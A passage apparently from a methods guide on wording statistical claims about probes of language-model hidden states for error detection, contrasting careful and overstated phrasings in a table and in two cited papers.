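| Below the margin: 0.012 [0.004, 0.020] | "The probe adds information to the baseline, but less than the margin." | "The probe significantly improves error detection." |
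| Equivalent: 0.002 [−0.010, 0.014] | "Any gain from adding this probe to this baseline is smaller than the margin." | "The hidden states contain nothing beyond length and confidence." |
| Unresolved: 0.015 [−0.020, 0.050] | "The data neither establish a gain nor rule out one larger than the margin." | "The probe is no better than length." |

The overstatement in the first row turns an outside classifier's prediction into a claim about what the model knows. In the second row, "significantly" is statistically correct, but many readers will take it to mean "substantially". The third row generalizes from one probe to all the information in the hidden states.

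"The probe is no better than length" would misstate this result. The interval is too wide to show that the gain is close to zero. The gain is also measured over a baseline that includes several shortcuts besides length, so the probe could easily beat length alone and still give this result.

Published papers sometimes describe the same result both carefully and carelessly. Mishra and colleagues write that their probe performs "on par" with entropy and "matches" it, but elsewhere they acknowledge that their sample is too small to settle the comparison. They also report that the probe ranked higher in 72% of bootstrap resamples. This is no extra evidence for the probe, because it would have to rank higher in about 97.5% of resamples for a 95% interval to exclude zero.

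Subhnil and colleagues word their main comparison more carefully, writing that the probe "exceeds the text baseline without meeting the margin". They also list each claim in a table with its evidence and a verdict, including the comparisons that failed or were inconclusive. They count a lead below the margin as a failure even when its interval excludes zero.
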